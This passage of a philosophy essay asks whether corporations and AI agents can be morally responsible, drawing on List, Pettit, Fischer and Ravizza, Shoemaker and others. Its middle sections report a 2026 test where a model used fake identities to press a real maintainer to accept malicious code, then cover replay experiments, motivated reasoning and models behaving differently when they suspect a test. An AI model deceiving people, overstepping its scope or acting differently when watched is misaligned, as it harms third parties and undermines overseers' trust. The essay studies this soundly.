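Companies also give false explanations. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that Volkswagen's diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical issues and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the truth only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper explanation.

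Volkswagen was still conversable, because it could have given the true reason and acted on the regulators' objections. It chose to lie, and people blame it for the lie as well as the pollution. A model that leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning might be in the same position, or it might be unable to identify what led to its action. In the first case, its silence would be something like deceit, which counts toward its being a responsible agent, though a bad one. In the second, its explanations would be guesses about itself, and it could truthfully say that it had misread its own mind, an excuse Pettit denies to spokespersons. Google's percentages alone do not show which case applies.

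Brophy reports that language models often construct their explanations after the decision, and suggests judging those explanations by whether the public can understand and assess them, not by whether they match the model's inner workings. This standard is reasonable for a machine that explains a hospital's rules to patients, but it is too weak for blame, because a persuasive explanation that had no influence on the decision gives others nothing to correct. List mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder. For a language-model agent, a log of its text would not be enough, because any reason the agent left out of its text would also be missing from the log.

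### An agent with one fixed purpose

Some agents may be unable to weigh moral reasons because of what people built them to do. Piovarchy imagines ACME Co., whose constitution forbids it to consider the environment when profit is at stake. ACME destroys forest in the Amazon, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials to get away with it. It can't make the relevant judgment or can't act on it, so it isn't responsible under List and Pettit's conditions. Yet villagers blame ACME, and they would probably keep blaming it if they learned about its constitution.

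Piovarchy concludes that the conditions are too strict. He defends an attributionist theory, on which an agent is to blame if its action expresses an objectionable judgment about what matters, even if it could not have judged otherwise. ACME may be unable to recognize the villagers' moral claims, but it can still treat their suffering as no reason to stop. List and Pettit could answer that the blame belongs to the people who wrote ACME's constitution. Piovarchy accepts that these people are to blame, but thinks ACME is too.

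Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, uses a similar agent to argue that the conditions are too weak. His "one-dimensional valuer" can consider moral reasons, but it always follows its defining aim when the two conflict. He argues that a company whose defining aim is to maximize profit is under rational pressure to become such an agent. An oil company that merely aims to make a profit can drill in a desert and leave a fragile stretch of the Brazilian coast alone, but one that must maximize profit has to drill in both places. Altner thinks that this agent can meet List and Pettit's three conditions, yet nobody can have a real moral argument with it, because no moral reason could ever override its aim. On his view, people can call it ruthless but can't hold it to account as a full member of the moral community.

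ACME never considers the moral reason, whereas Altner's company considers it but always overrides it. Altner's company could pass List and Pettit's test only on a weak reading of control, as the ability to choose between options. Under Pettit's own wording, an agent must be able to do what its moral judgment requires because the judgment requires it, and a company that always puts its aim first can't do that. Altner's case is therefore a good reason to prefer Pettit's wording. Real companies may not be like this, since a firm can adopt a safety rule that costs it money and remain the same firm. Altner replies that members who restrict a defining aim on moral grounds act outside their roles and create a new agent, but that seems an odd description of a board that votes to stop drilling.

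A language-model agent's instructions may give it a single purpose, but its model also has habits from training that can conflict with that purpose. An assessor can find out which prevails by keeping the instruction to fill the shelves and steadily increasing the risk, from a torn label to a possible allergen to contaminated formula. If the agent withdraws no products at any level of risk, it is like ACME or Altner's company, and the next step is to ask who made it that way. An old stock-control program would withdraw nothing either, but even Piovarchy would have no reason to blame it, because it makes no judgment about what matters.

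### Borrowed conversability

A company can discuss right and wrong because its employees can. A skeptic might therefore say that the company only borrows its conversability from them, and that an AI system has no human members to borrow it from. List replies that a company is conversable if it responds to reasons as a whole, whatever mechanism makes this possible. An AI system would need a different mechanism from a company's, but different mechanisms can produce the same ability. He does not claim that any AI system is truly conversable yet.

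His reply shows that AI systems could be conversable, but it removes much of the support the corporate case seemed to provide. We have good reason to expect a well-run company to understand an objection because people who understand it sit on its committees, whereas an assessor of an AI system needs direct evidence that the new mechanism works.

Pettit also thinks that a company forms attitudes only when its members accept some form of words, whereas people sometimes form them through processes they are unaware of. If he is right, somebody must at some point have accepted a company's real reasons in words, and investigators may be able to find those words. His claim is too strong, because a firm that always promotes managers who skip maintenance can have a policy that nobody has stated. But its managers could still describe the pattern if a court asked them. A model's decision, by contrast,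 may depend on internal processes that nobody has described and that do not appear in its written reasoning.

Pettit accepts that a group has no mind of its own if one person decides everything for it. The same is true of an AI agent that can only repeat answers its operator has approved, so anyone who wants to challenge those answers should address the operator.

On this evidence, Volkswagen and an agent like the retailer's compare as follows.

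| Requirement | Volkswagen | Language-model agent with real permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Morally significant choice | Met | Met when its permissions let it seriously affect people |
| Moral judgment | Met | Partly met: models often give sensible verdicts, but rewording and social pressure have changed them |
| Knowledge | Met: supervisors knew, and the company could have checked | Partly met: it can search and ask, but others control what it sees, and it may mistake real events for a test |
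| Control | Met: complying was costly but possible | Partly met: it can choose between actions, but whether moral judgment guides the choice is unknown |
| Stated reasons are the ones it acts on | Not met for over a year, because it lied, though it could have told the truth | Unknown: training can separate the two |
| Moral reasons can override its purpose | Met: it could have put the law before sales | Unknown until someone raises the stakes and observes what it does |

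## Testing whether the agent responds to reasons

A company or an AI agent can judge that an act is wrong and do it anyway, so an assessor has to find out whether the judgment affects what the agent does. Pettit's value sensitivity requires that it does, but does not include a way to check. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a more detailed account of this kind of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They wrote about human beings, but an assessor can turn their account into an experiment on an AI agent.

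### Fischer and Ravizza's account of control

Fischer and Ravizza use a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced. A surgeon has secretly put a device in a voter's brain that will make him vote for the surgeon's favorite candidate if he shows any sign of preferring the other. He votes for the favorite on his own, so the device never activates. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems fully responsible for his vote. Fischer and Ravizza infer that responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the act, which they call the mechanism. De Haan's case of John supports the opposite conclusion, since de Haan thinks it unfair to hold John to moral duties even while the neuroscientist leaves him alone.

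Fischer and Ravizza judge whether a mechanism gives an agent control by imagining it operating in situations where the agent has good reason to act differently. They look for reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognize reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. They set separate standards for recognizing reasons and for acting on them.

Receptivity is the ability to recognize reasons, and an agent must recognize them in a pattern that other people can understand. Suppose a toy company would treat an injury to one child as a reason to recall a toy, but not injuries to ten children. It recognizes a reason, but so strangely that nobody could rely on it to recognize the next one. Some of the reasons an agent recognizes must also be moral, which rules out animals and very young children.

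Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognizes, and its standard is much lower. The mechanism must lead the agent to do otherwise because of a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. A higher standard would excuse anyone with a weak will, such as a man who knows he is too drunk to drive but drives home anyway. Fischer and Ravizza hold that if he would have taken a taxi on seeing a police car outside, he could also have acted on the danger to other people. They think that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any.

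Alfred Mele gives a good counterexample. Fred is so afraid of leaving home that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would run outside if the house caught fire. His reaction to a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. So it seems safer to check whether an agent can act on the kind of reason it ignored.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A girl comes to see that her choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly resent or praise her for them, and has evidence for this view of herself. If a hypnotist later plants a desire in her without her knowledge, she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism behind it.

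### Whether corporations have this control

Kendy Hess argues in "The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)" (2014) that companies can act from reasons-responsive mechanisms of their own, against critics who think companies are puppets of outside forces and so cannot be free. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, quotes Hess's view that a corporation's structure embodies "a logically coherent set of commitments about fact and value." Courtenage adds that a company has control if it can represent its options, evaluate them and carry out its choice, in a way that does not reduce to its members' choices. For example, a chemical company that dumps waste in a river could have compared the money it would save with the harm it would do, and paid for proper disposal instead.

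The ferry company at Zeebrugge shows how a company can fail to use its capacity to respond to reasons. Managers had dismissed the captains' requests for indicator lights, but within days of the disaster the company fitted them to other ships in its fleet. It could evidently recognize a reason to fit the lights and act on it. A skeptic can reply that the company may have been responding to the public scandal over the 193 deaths rather than to the safety argument. Either response would meet Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity. Fred's case suggests a stricter standard, by which better evidence would be the company spending money on safety after a warning but before an accident.

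Companies also plausibly own their decision-making mechanisms. They apologize, pay compensation and explain to shareholders how their decisions affected the year's results. Even if lawyers write the apology, courts and customers give the company plenty of evidence that its decisions have effects and that others blame it for them.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that companies or robots have the control that responsibility requires, because other agents determine what they value. Directors and shareholders set a company's aims and can change them, and engineers do the same for a robot. On this view, responding to reasons is not enough for responsibility if somebody else has decided which reasons will count. Directors who change an aim by a proper vote are at least using the company's own procedure. A robot has no such procedure, so their argument is harder to answer for robots than for companies.

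### Varying one reason at a time

Fischer and Ravizza could only imagine what a person would have done if the reasons had been different. An assessor can often test this with a language-model agent by restoring its records to the moment before a decision, changing the reasons, and running the agent again.

Suppose the retailer's ordering agent is about to book an overnight delivery that will fill the shelves by morning. The assessor makes two copies of the agent's records. To one she adds that the only available driver has already worked for 16 hours, and to the other that he has worked for the firm for 16 years. Because a model's output varies, she runs the agent 100 times on each copy and counts the bookings. If it books the delivery 10 times with the first copy and 95 times with the second, the driver's tiredness affected its decision.

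She can test for an understandable pattern by changing the 16 hours to 8, 12 and 20. An agent that refuses at 12 hours but books the driver at 20 is following some other rule or no rule. She should also ask a separate copy whether the booking would be dangerous. If the agent calls it dangerous and books it anyway, it can recognize the reason but does not act on it. If it sees no danger, it may not recognize the reason.

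Keshet would deny that even a perfect score shows control. He argues that a reasoning model may write several candidate answers and select the most frequent or consistent one without understanding them as competing reasons. If recognizing a reason requires the intrinsic intentionality he describes, no behavioral experiment can show that an agent recognizes one. But he accepts that free will depends on acting for reasons rather than on unpredictability, so a poor score should count against control even on his view.

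### The attack on a software maintainer

A July 2026 test of Mythos 5 by the AI Security Institute (AISI) led to an experiment of this kind. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag," from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and ran the tests without the usual safeguards against hacking. In the worst run, the model used fake accounts to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The code was rejected, and investigators found no real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

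The model had described the people it targeted as "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know when the model understood its actions were real. If the model reasonably believed the maintainer was fictional, it might have an excuse. Anthropic had investigated four other incidents in which this excuse was stronger, because the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model online.

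In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the belief mattered. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorized target and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

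The researchers ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, and the attack rate did not change. With all 16, the model attacked in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, the model needed only about four clarifications to call the attack harmful and out of scope more often than not. They then added a section that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

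### Recognizing a reason without acting on it

The ban made a large difference, although the summary already contained most of the facts behind it. Mythos 5 reacted to the instruction, but not detectably to the harm that justified it. It probably meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity, since it sometimes does otherwise for a sufficient reason. But it resembles Fred, who reacts to fire and not to a wedding, so its obedience to the ban is weak evidence that it could have stopped for the maintainer's sake.

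The experiment did not fully isolate one reason, because the researchers added clarifications in random combinations and some concerned the usefulness of the attack as well as its harm. According to one, nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. The summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may have been following an existing plan without considering the clarifications. Because the model attacked in every run, the experiment could not detect a reason that influenced the model but not enough to stop it.

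The direct questions may also have tested a different mechanism from the one that led to the attack. Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity in the mechanism that produced the act. If the model uses one process to answer short questions and another to pursue long tasks, its good answers show little about the process behind the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, though they had too little information about the training to check.

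Mythos 5's explanations make it less likely that it had simply missed the evidence. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers. The file contained instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. In 12% of answers, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. The longer an attack went on, the more often the model reached that conclusion, even with all 16 clarifications in its summary. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favor of finishing the task.

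We don't usually accept motivated reasoning as an excuse from people. A driver who persuades himself that four drinks have not affected him is still to blame for a crash he causes, because he could have judged the evidence honestly. It is much less certain that Mythos 5 could have judged the evidence honestly during its task.

The replays also do not settle how to judge the original attack, which happened without the clarifications. They show that a true belief would probably not have stopped Mythos 5, but not that it had one in July. Similarly, a hunter who shoots a man he takes for a deer, and would have shot him anyway had he known, is appallingly indifferent but has not knowingly killed anyone.

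### Newer models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, each with a legitimate target and outsiders whom the model could attack instead. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
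|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
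| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of attempted delivery does not by itself show that a model responds to harm. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5 seldom attempted delivery here, but in the replays of the July incident it often continued an attack that, when asked, it called harmful. The replays began with the attack already under way, so Opus 5 may be better at not starting an attack than at stopping one.

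Newer models do not always behave better. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery far more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but its rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model may attack more than it would in real life if it thinks its target is imaginary, or less if it thinks somebody is testing its restraint.

The second kind of suspicion affects the newer Anthropic models, which considered that the task might be a test of their behavior much more often than Mythos 5 did (2% of runs). Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better values. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest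 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes another Anthropic assessment, which found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The gap between 30% and 0.3% for the same model shows how much the result depends on the test.

The newer models' results are still good evidence of receptivity. A model that holds back because it suspects a test must recognize that the attack is wrong, or it would not know how to pass. We don't know whether it would hold back for the victim's sake. An assessor could investigate this by varying the signs of a test while keeping the harm the same. If the model attacks more often when the signs are removed, it was holding back at least partly because it thought it was being watched.

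These tests need care because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's attempt to detect such awareness from models' internal activity. The investigation linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Anyone assessing whether a model responds to reasons needs that estimate more than the percentages.

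### The manipulation objection

An agent might respond to reasons very well and still have an excuse if somebody else gave it the values it uses to weigh them. Courtenage argues that designers predetermine the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses, which puts the machine in the position of a person who is being covertly manipulated.

Mele's example of two philosophers shows why this objection is serious. Ann works very hard because, over many years, she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but more relaxed, so their dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The next day Beth works as hard as Ann and responds to the same reasons. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in living this way and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her own values and left her unable to give up the new ones. Hakli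 and Mäkelä apply this account to robots and conclude that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had every capacity of a moral agent. Varying the reasons given to an agent cannot answer this objection, since Ann and Beth would get the same score.

The comparison with Beth fits Mythos 5 imperfectly. The dean got the hard worker he wanted, but there is no sign that Anthropic wanted a model that invents identities to deceive programmers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, because such reasoning helped models complete tasks. But an unintended cause can also excuse an agent. If a brain tumor makes a gentle man violent, we would hesitate to blame him, even though nobody manipulated him. Blame seems to depend on whether the agent could assess its values and change them, regardless of whether anyone chose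 them for it.

Courtenage allows an exception for weak design, in which designers specify a machine's purpose so abstractly that the machine keeps enough freedom to be responsible. Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, may be an example. She looks after a sick girl, decides that a construction machine is causing the illness, and considers giving up some of her own vital fluid to destroy it. People gave Klara her purpose, but she came up with the theory and the plan herself. An AI agent can also find unplanned ways to reach a goal, but that doesn't mean it can question the goal.

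People design companies too, and founders usually give them a purpose. Courtenage thinks the objection doesn't apply to companies because they choose through human members, who are free. A director can ask whether the company should still sell cigarettes, and the board can vote to stop. This is a real difference from a machine, but it answers the objection only for companies whose structure lets members raise such questions and act on the answers. It would not answer it for Piovarchy's ACME Co., whose constitution excludes environmental considerations from its decisions.

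Courtenage's answer also brings back Bhargava and Velasquez's complaint that the members are the only responsible agents, since if the freedom belongs to the members, the blame may too. The best reply is that the company can combine their free judgments into a decision that none of them made, as the three workers' company did. A defender of corporate responsibility therefore needs both members who are free enough to revise the company's values and a procedure that makes the result the company's own.

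### Upbringing and training

Parents instill values in children who are too young to assess them. If that were enough to excuse what people do, nobody would be responsible for anything. Derk Pereboom argues for something close to this conclusion with a series of cases about a murderer called Plum. In the first case, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trains him strictly to be selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man whose character has ordinary causes. Pereboom finds no difference between neighboring cases that could make Plum deserve blame in one and not in the next, and anyone who wants to blame people but excuse machines has to find one.

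Mele's account suggests that timing matters, because the brainwashers bypassed abilities that Beth already had, whereas a toddler has none to bypass. A language model at the start of its training has none either, so its first training is more like infancy than brainwashing. Beth is more like a finished model that a developer retrains, or an agent whose operator rewrites its instructions overnight. The manipulation objection to holding an AI system responsible for a value is therefore stronger if someone recently installed that value in place of another than if the system has had it from the start.

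Another difference is that a child usually goes on to revise her early values. As a teenager, she argues with her parents, meets people who live by other values and gives up some of what she learned at home. A model's training text contains far more disagreement about values than any teenager meets, and a trained model can criticize its own values when asked. But this criticism doesn't normally change the model, because the model cannot retrain itself.

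On Fischer and Ravizza's account, growing up is also how people come to own the mechanisms behind their actions, and Mythos 5 does badly on ownership. Given enough clarifications, it usually called the attack harmful when the researchers questioned it, yet it kept attacking in separate runs with the same clarifications. A person who condemned an act and did it anyway might be a hypocrite, who knows the act is hers and does not care, or she might have a compulsion she does not regard as part of herself. Mythos 5's answers do not show which comparison is closer, because a model can learn to write "I was wrong" without accepting that anyone could fairly resent it for what it did.

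## Deciding whether responsibility requires emotions

Someone who accepts that others may fairly resent her will usually feel guilty. Companies and AI systems can issue apologies, but few philosophers think companies feel anything, and nobody knows whether any AI system does. If responsibility requires a capacity for guilt, perhaps neither deserves blame, however well it reasons about right and wrong.

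### Blame as a demand

Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a bus passenger who steps on your toe and hurts you badly. You might well be angry with him. If you then realized that the driver had braked suddenly and thrown him against you, your toe would hurt just as much, but your anger would probably fade because you would no longer think he had been careless toward you.

Peter Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), introduced the term "reactive attitudes" for responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. You can resent how someone treats you, be indignant about how they treat a stranger, and feel guilty about how you treat them. Strawson contrasted these with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, cure or train. A mother whose two-year-old bites her may be annoyed, but she tries to teach him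 not to bite instead of resenting him. Regulators could take the objective attitude toward a company or an AI system.

Many philosophers have since argued that when we blame someone, we also ask something of them. The argument against blaming companies and AI systems builds on this idea.

1. To blame an agent is to address a demand to it, for example that it recognize what it did to its victim.
2. It makes sense to address a demand only to an agent that can take it up.
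3. An agent can take up this demand only if it can feel guilt or a similar emotion.
4. Companies and AI systems cannot feel anything.
5. So it makes no sense to blame them.

Michael McKenna defends a version of the third premise by comparing blame to a conversation in an emotional language. He thinks an agent has to be able to feel resentment to understand what others are asking of it when they resent it.

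The fourth premise is fairly safe for companies. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents have no conscious experience, drawing on a theory that links consciousness to how a system integrates information. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, adds that if companies were conscious, we would have reason to avoid causing them pain, yet no one thinks about fining or dissolving a company in those terms. A few philosophers defend group consciousness, as in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. The premise is less secure for AI systems, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Most of the debate is therefore about whether responsibility requires feeling at all.

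### What an angry person wants from BP

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed eleven workers and started an oil spill that lasted for months. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans, where he lived, was angry with BP but had trouble finding a target. Many people boycotted BP gas stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott mostly hurt independent owners.

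Shoemaker works out what angry people demand by looking at what ends their anger. Suppose a friend promises to help you move house and doesn't turn up. He might admit his fault, apologize or pay for movers, but psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than any of these. Shoemaker describes remorse as a painful recognition of what you did to someone, seen from that person's perspective. If you found out that your friend had faked his remorse, you would probably take back your forgiveness. Shoemaker concludes that angry blame is a demand for remorse, and that companies are not sensible targets for such blame because they cannot feel remorse.

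Shoemaker still thinks companies bear some responsibility. He calls a company answerable because it can weigh reasons, explain its decisions and change its policies, so people can properly criticize it and protest against it. But it lacks the empathy that angry blame calls for. Shoemaker calls being open to angry blame "accountability," whereas Pettit uses that word for having to bear the costs of a harm.

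Amy Sepinwall similarly argues that even if a corporation is a moral agent, it is not a proper target of blame, because guilt requires feeling. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, she explains that blaming someone seems to require that the person can feel bad about it, with a sinking feeling in the stomach. She also argues there that an agent needs emotion to know right from wrong, since it has to imagine how an act would feel to the person affected. This second argument goes further, because it would show that corporations are not moral agents at all.

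Baddorf applies Shoemaker's view to groups whose members all seem innocent. In 1979 an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. The pilot had not been told that the autopilot's route had been changed. According to Baddorf, the airline passed on such changes informally, as other airlines did, and no individual was responsible for telling the pilot. Bereaved relatives could criticize the airline and demand a better system. But if their anger was meant to make the wrongdoer feel some of what they had suffered, Baddorf would say the anger had no proper target.

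Baddorf's second argument depends on the theory that only conscious states are about things in their own right. On this theory, a company's plans are about oil or aircraft only because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret them that way. Baddorf thinks it absurd that what an observer finds useful should determine whether an agent is open to angry blame. List would reject the theory, since he holds that a group's beliefs and goals are real whether or not anyone interprets them. Baddorf's first argument is harder to answer because it does not depend on this theory.

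### Algorithms as moral zombies

The best-known argument of this kind about AI, in Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021), goes further than Shoemaker's. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are a kind of functional moral zombie, which might do what a moral person does without feeling anything, and that such a thing cannot be a moral agent. In her view, to understand what it means to inflict pain, one must have felt it. For an algorithm that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by numbers. She concludes that something that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

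Suppose the retailer's ordering agent has to decide whether to leave the suspect baby formula on sale. It can describe how a poisoned infant suffers and judge that harm to be worse than an empty shelf. Véliz would say the agent still does not understand why the harm matters.

One reply is that people often understand harms they have never felt. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that the pain is terrible and see a patient with one first. Véliz can answer that the doctor has had other pains and can extrapolate from them. The example therefore shows that an agent can understand a particular harm without having felt it, but not that an agent could understand harm without ever having felt anything. A language model has learned from an enormous number of descriptions of pain by people who felt it. The two sides disagree about whether descriptions are enough for a reader with no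 experience at all, and better performance by models would not settle that disagreement.

Véliz's argument would also exclude companies if only a company's own feelings counted. But, as with Keshet's test, a company might meet the requirement through its members, who know what pain is, whereas an AI system has no members.

### Doing the work of guilt without the feeling

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, attack the third premise. On their account, a responsible person who feels guilty believes that she did something bad through ill will or lack of regard, and her attention stays on it. She is disposed to accept criticism, compensate the victim and change her ways, and she does these things because she was at fault rather than to protect her reputation. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have a state that plays the same role, and that nothing important to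 responsibility is missing if the state does not feel like anything.

Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemical manufacturer whose competitor accuses it of polluting a river. A preliminary investigation suggests the accusation is true, and the board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive cleanup. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was mistaken. A longer investigation then shows that the competitor caused the pollution and lied about it. The company withdraws its apology, publishes the evidence and considers retaliating. Björnsson and Hess count this response as the corporate equivalent of indignation.

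They answer the objection that guilt has to hurt by arguing that pain matters because it disrupts a person and she wants to avoid it. A company trying to change its values, they argue, will come into conflict with its own established habits, which is also disruptive and unwelcome. The comparison is a little strained, since a merger also disrupts a company but isn't remorse. Their better point is that anyone who accepts that a company can have beliefs without inner experience needs to explain why it can't be guilty without it.

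Baddorf answers with the example of a gym teacher who publicly shames a student for playing badly. The embarrassment makes the student notice her mistakes, apologize to her teammates and try harder, although she has done nothing morally wrong. Baddorf infers that a state can inform and motivate an agent without being guilt. That is true, but Björnsson and Hess also require the agent to believe that it did wrong through a lack of regard for others, and the student has no such belief. The example therefore does not show that guilt requires a feeling.

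Björnsson also asked Shoemaker to imagine that BP had investigated itself with independent experts, admitted that it had neglected safety, repaired what damage it could and met regularly to consider what it should have done differently. Shoemaker replies that these are only decisions and actions, whereas angry people want the feeling behind them. He says that if he began to doubt BP's sincerity, there would be no further fact to discover.

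But internal emails might show that BP planned to drop the safety work once the newspapers lost interest. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company is sincere when what it says or does is meant to express certain values and those values actually guide it. On this account, investigators could find out whether BP meant its apology. Shoemaker concedes that if blame demands sincerity, a company could partly provide it by committing in advance to a costly response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong. He thinks companies would have to do much more than they do now.

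After this concession, the two sides disagree about less than the word "unblamable" suggests. Both accept that people can criticize a company, ask for its reasons and demand that it change. Shoemaker is right that some victims also want the wrongdoer to feel what they felt, and no company can give them that. That does not obviously make the company less blameworthy, because a demand can be fair even if it will never be fully met.

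### Members who feel on the company's behalf

Deborah Tollefsen, who applied interpretivism to organizations, looks for the missing feelings in a company's employees. People are often ashamed of what their employer has done, even if they had no part in it. Tollefsen suggests that a company might have the emotional capacities of a moral agent through such feelings, but accepts that this is not quite the same as the company having the feelings itself. LeBar (2019) points out that Björnsson and Hess's view also requires the collective itself to have the relevant properties, and that it is not enough for its members to have them.

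Samsung's apology for the Galaxy Note 7 illustrates the difficulty. When the company recalled the phone a few weeks after launch, it published a letter, signed by the executive Gregory Lee, that said "we are truly sorry." Altner remarks that even if Lee was truly sorry, this means little unless it affected what Samsung did. If Samsung had kept making the same phone, Lee's sorrow would have given customers no reason to think that the company felt remorse.

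Members' emotions can still matter in how a company works. An engineer who feels guilty about a near miss may insist on a new inspection, and a company can give people like her the authority to stop production. Her guilt helps to produce the company's response, much as pain helps to produce a person's response. Paul Russell suggested to Björnsson and Hess that a company's guilt would normally be deeper if its members shared it. They agree, but they think it can be robust enough even if members don't.

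This reply does not carry over to an AI system, which has no members to feel anything for it. A developer may be ashamed of what her model did, but her shame does not belong to the model. The people who wrote the training text do not know what the model is doing now, so they cannot respond to it. A team of models has members, but they cannot supply feelings if none of them has any. If the AI system works inside a company, the employees can feel guilty about what it did, but their guilt helps make the company a fit target of blame, not the AI system.

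### Whether it can be addressed and can answer

In April 2017, officers seriously injured David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, while dragging him off a United Airlines flight. United at first blamed Dao, which made people angrier. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, use the case to show how much corporate blame depends on the company's response to being blamed. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of the second-person standpoint, the perspective people take when they make and acknowledge claims on one another.

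Their account replaces the capacity for guilt with three conditions. Others must be able to form reactive attitudes toward the company, expressing those attitudes must be able to start a dialogue with it, and the company must be able to recognize the authority of the people who address it. To explain authority, they imagine that Jane tells John his behavior is harassment. If John stops only because he thinks harassment is bad in general, he is not yet recognizing Jane's authority. He recognizes it if he also stops because she is entitled to demand it.

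A company needs some way to receive such demands. Hiring someone to read complaints on Twitter is not enough unless that person has to pass them to the people who make decisions. The company also has to give the demands weight for the right reason. Morrison and colleagues describe an imaginary charity that learns a staff member has sexually abused children at one of its schools. The charity covers up the abuse to protect its funding, because its culture lets it consider the victims only as a threat to its mission. It can reason and revise its goals, but it can't recognize the children's authority, so on this account it is not a moral agent.

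Morrison and colleagues reply to Shoemaker that nobody can be certain of another person's sincerity either, so a credible signal is the most we can ask of anyone. They do not claim that any actual company meets their conditions, but they think the best reason to expect that one could is its members' own ability to see things from another person's standpoint. Here again, an AI system differs from a company because it has no members.

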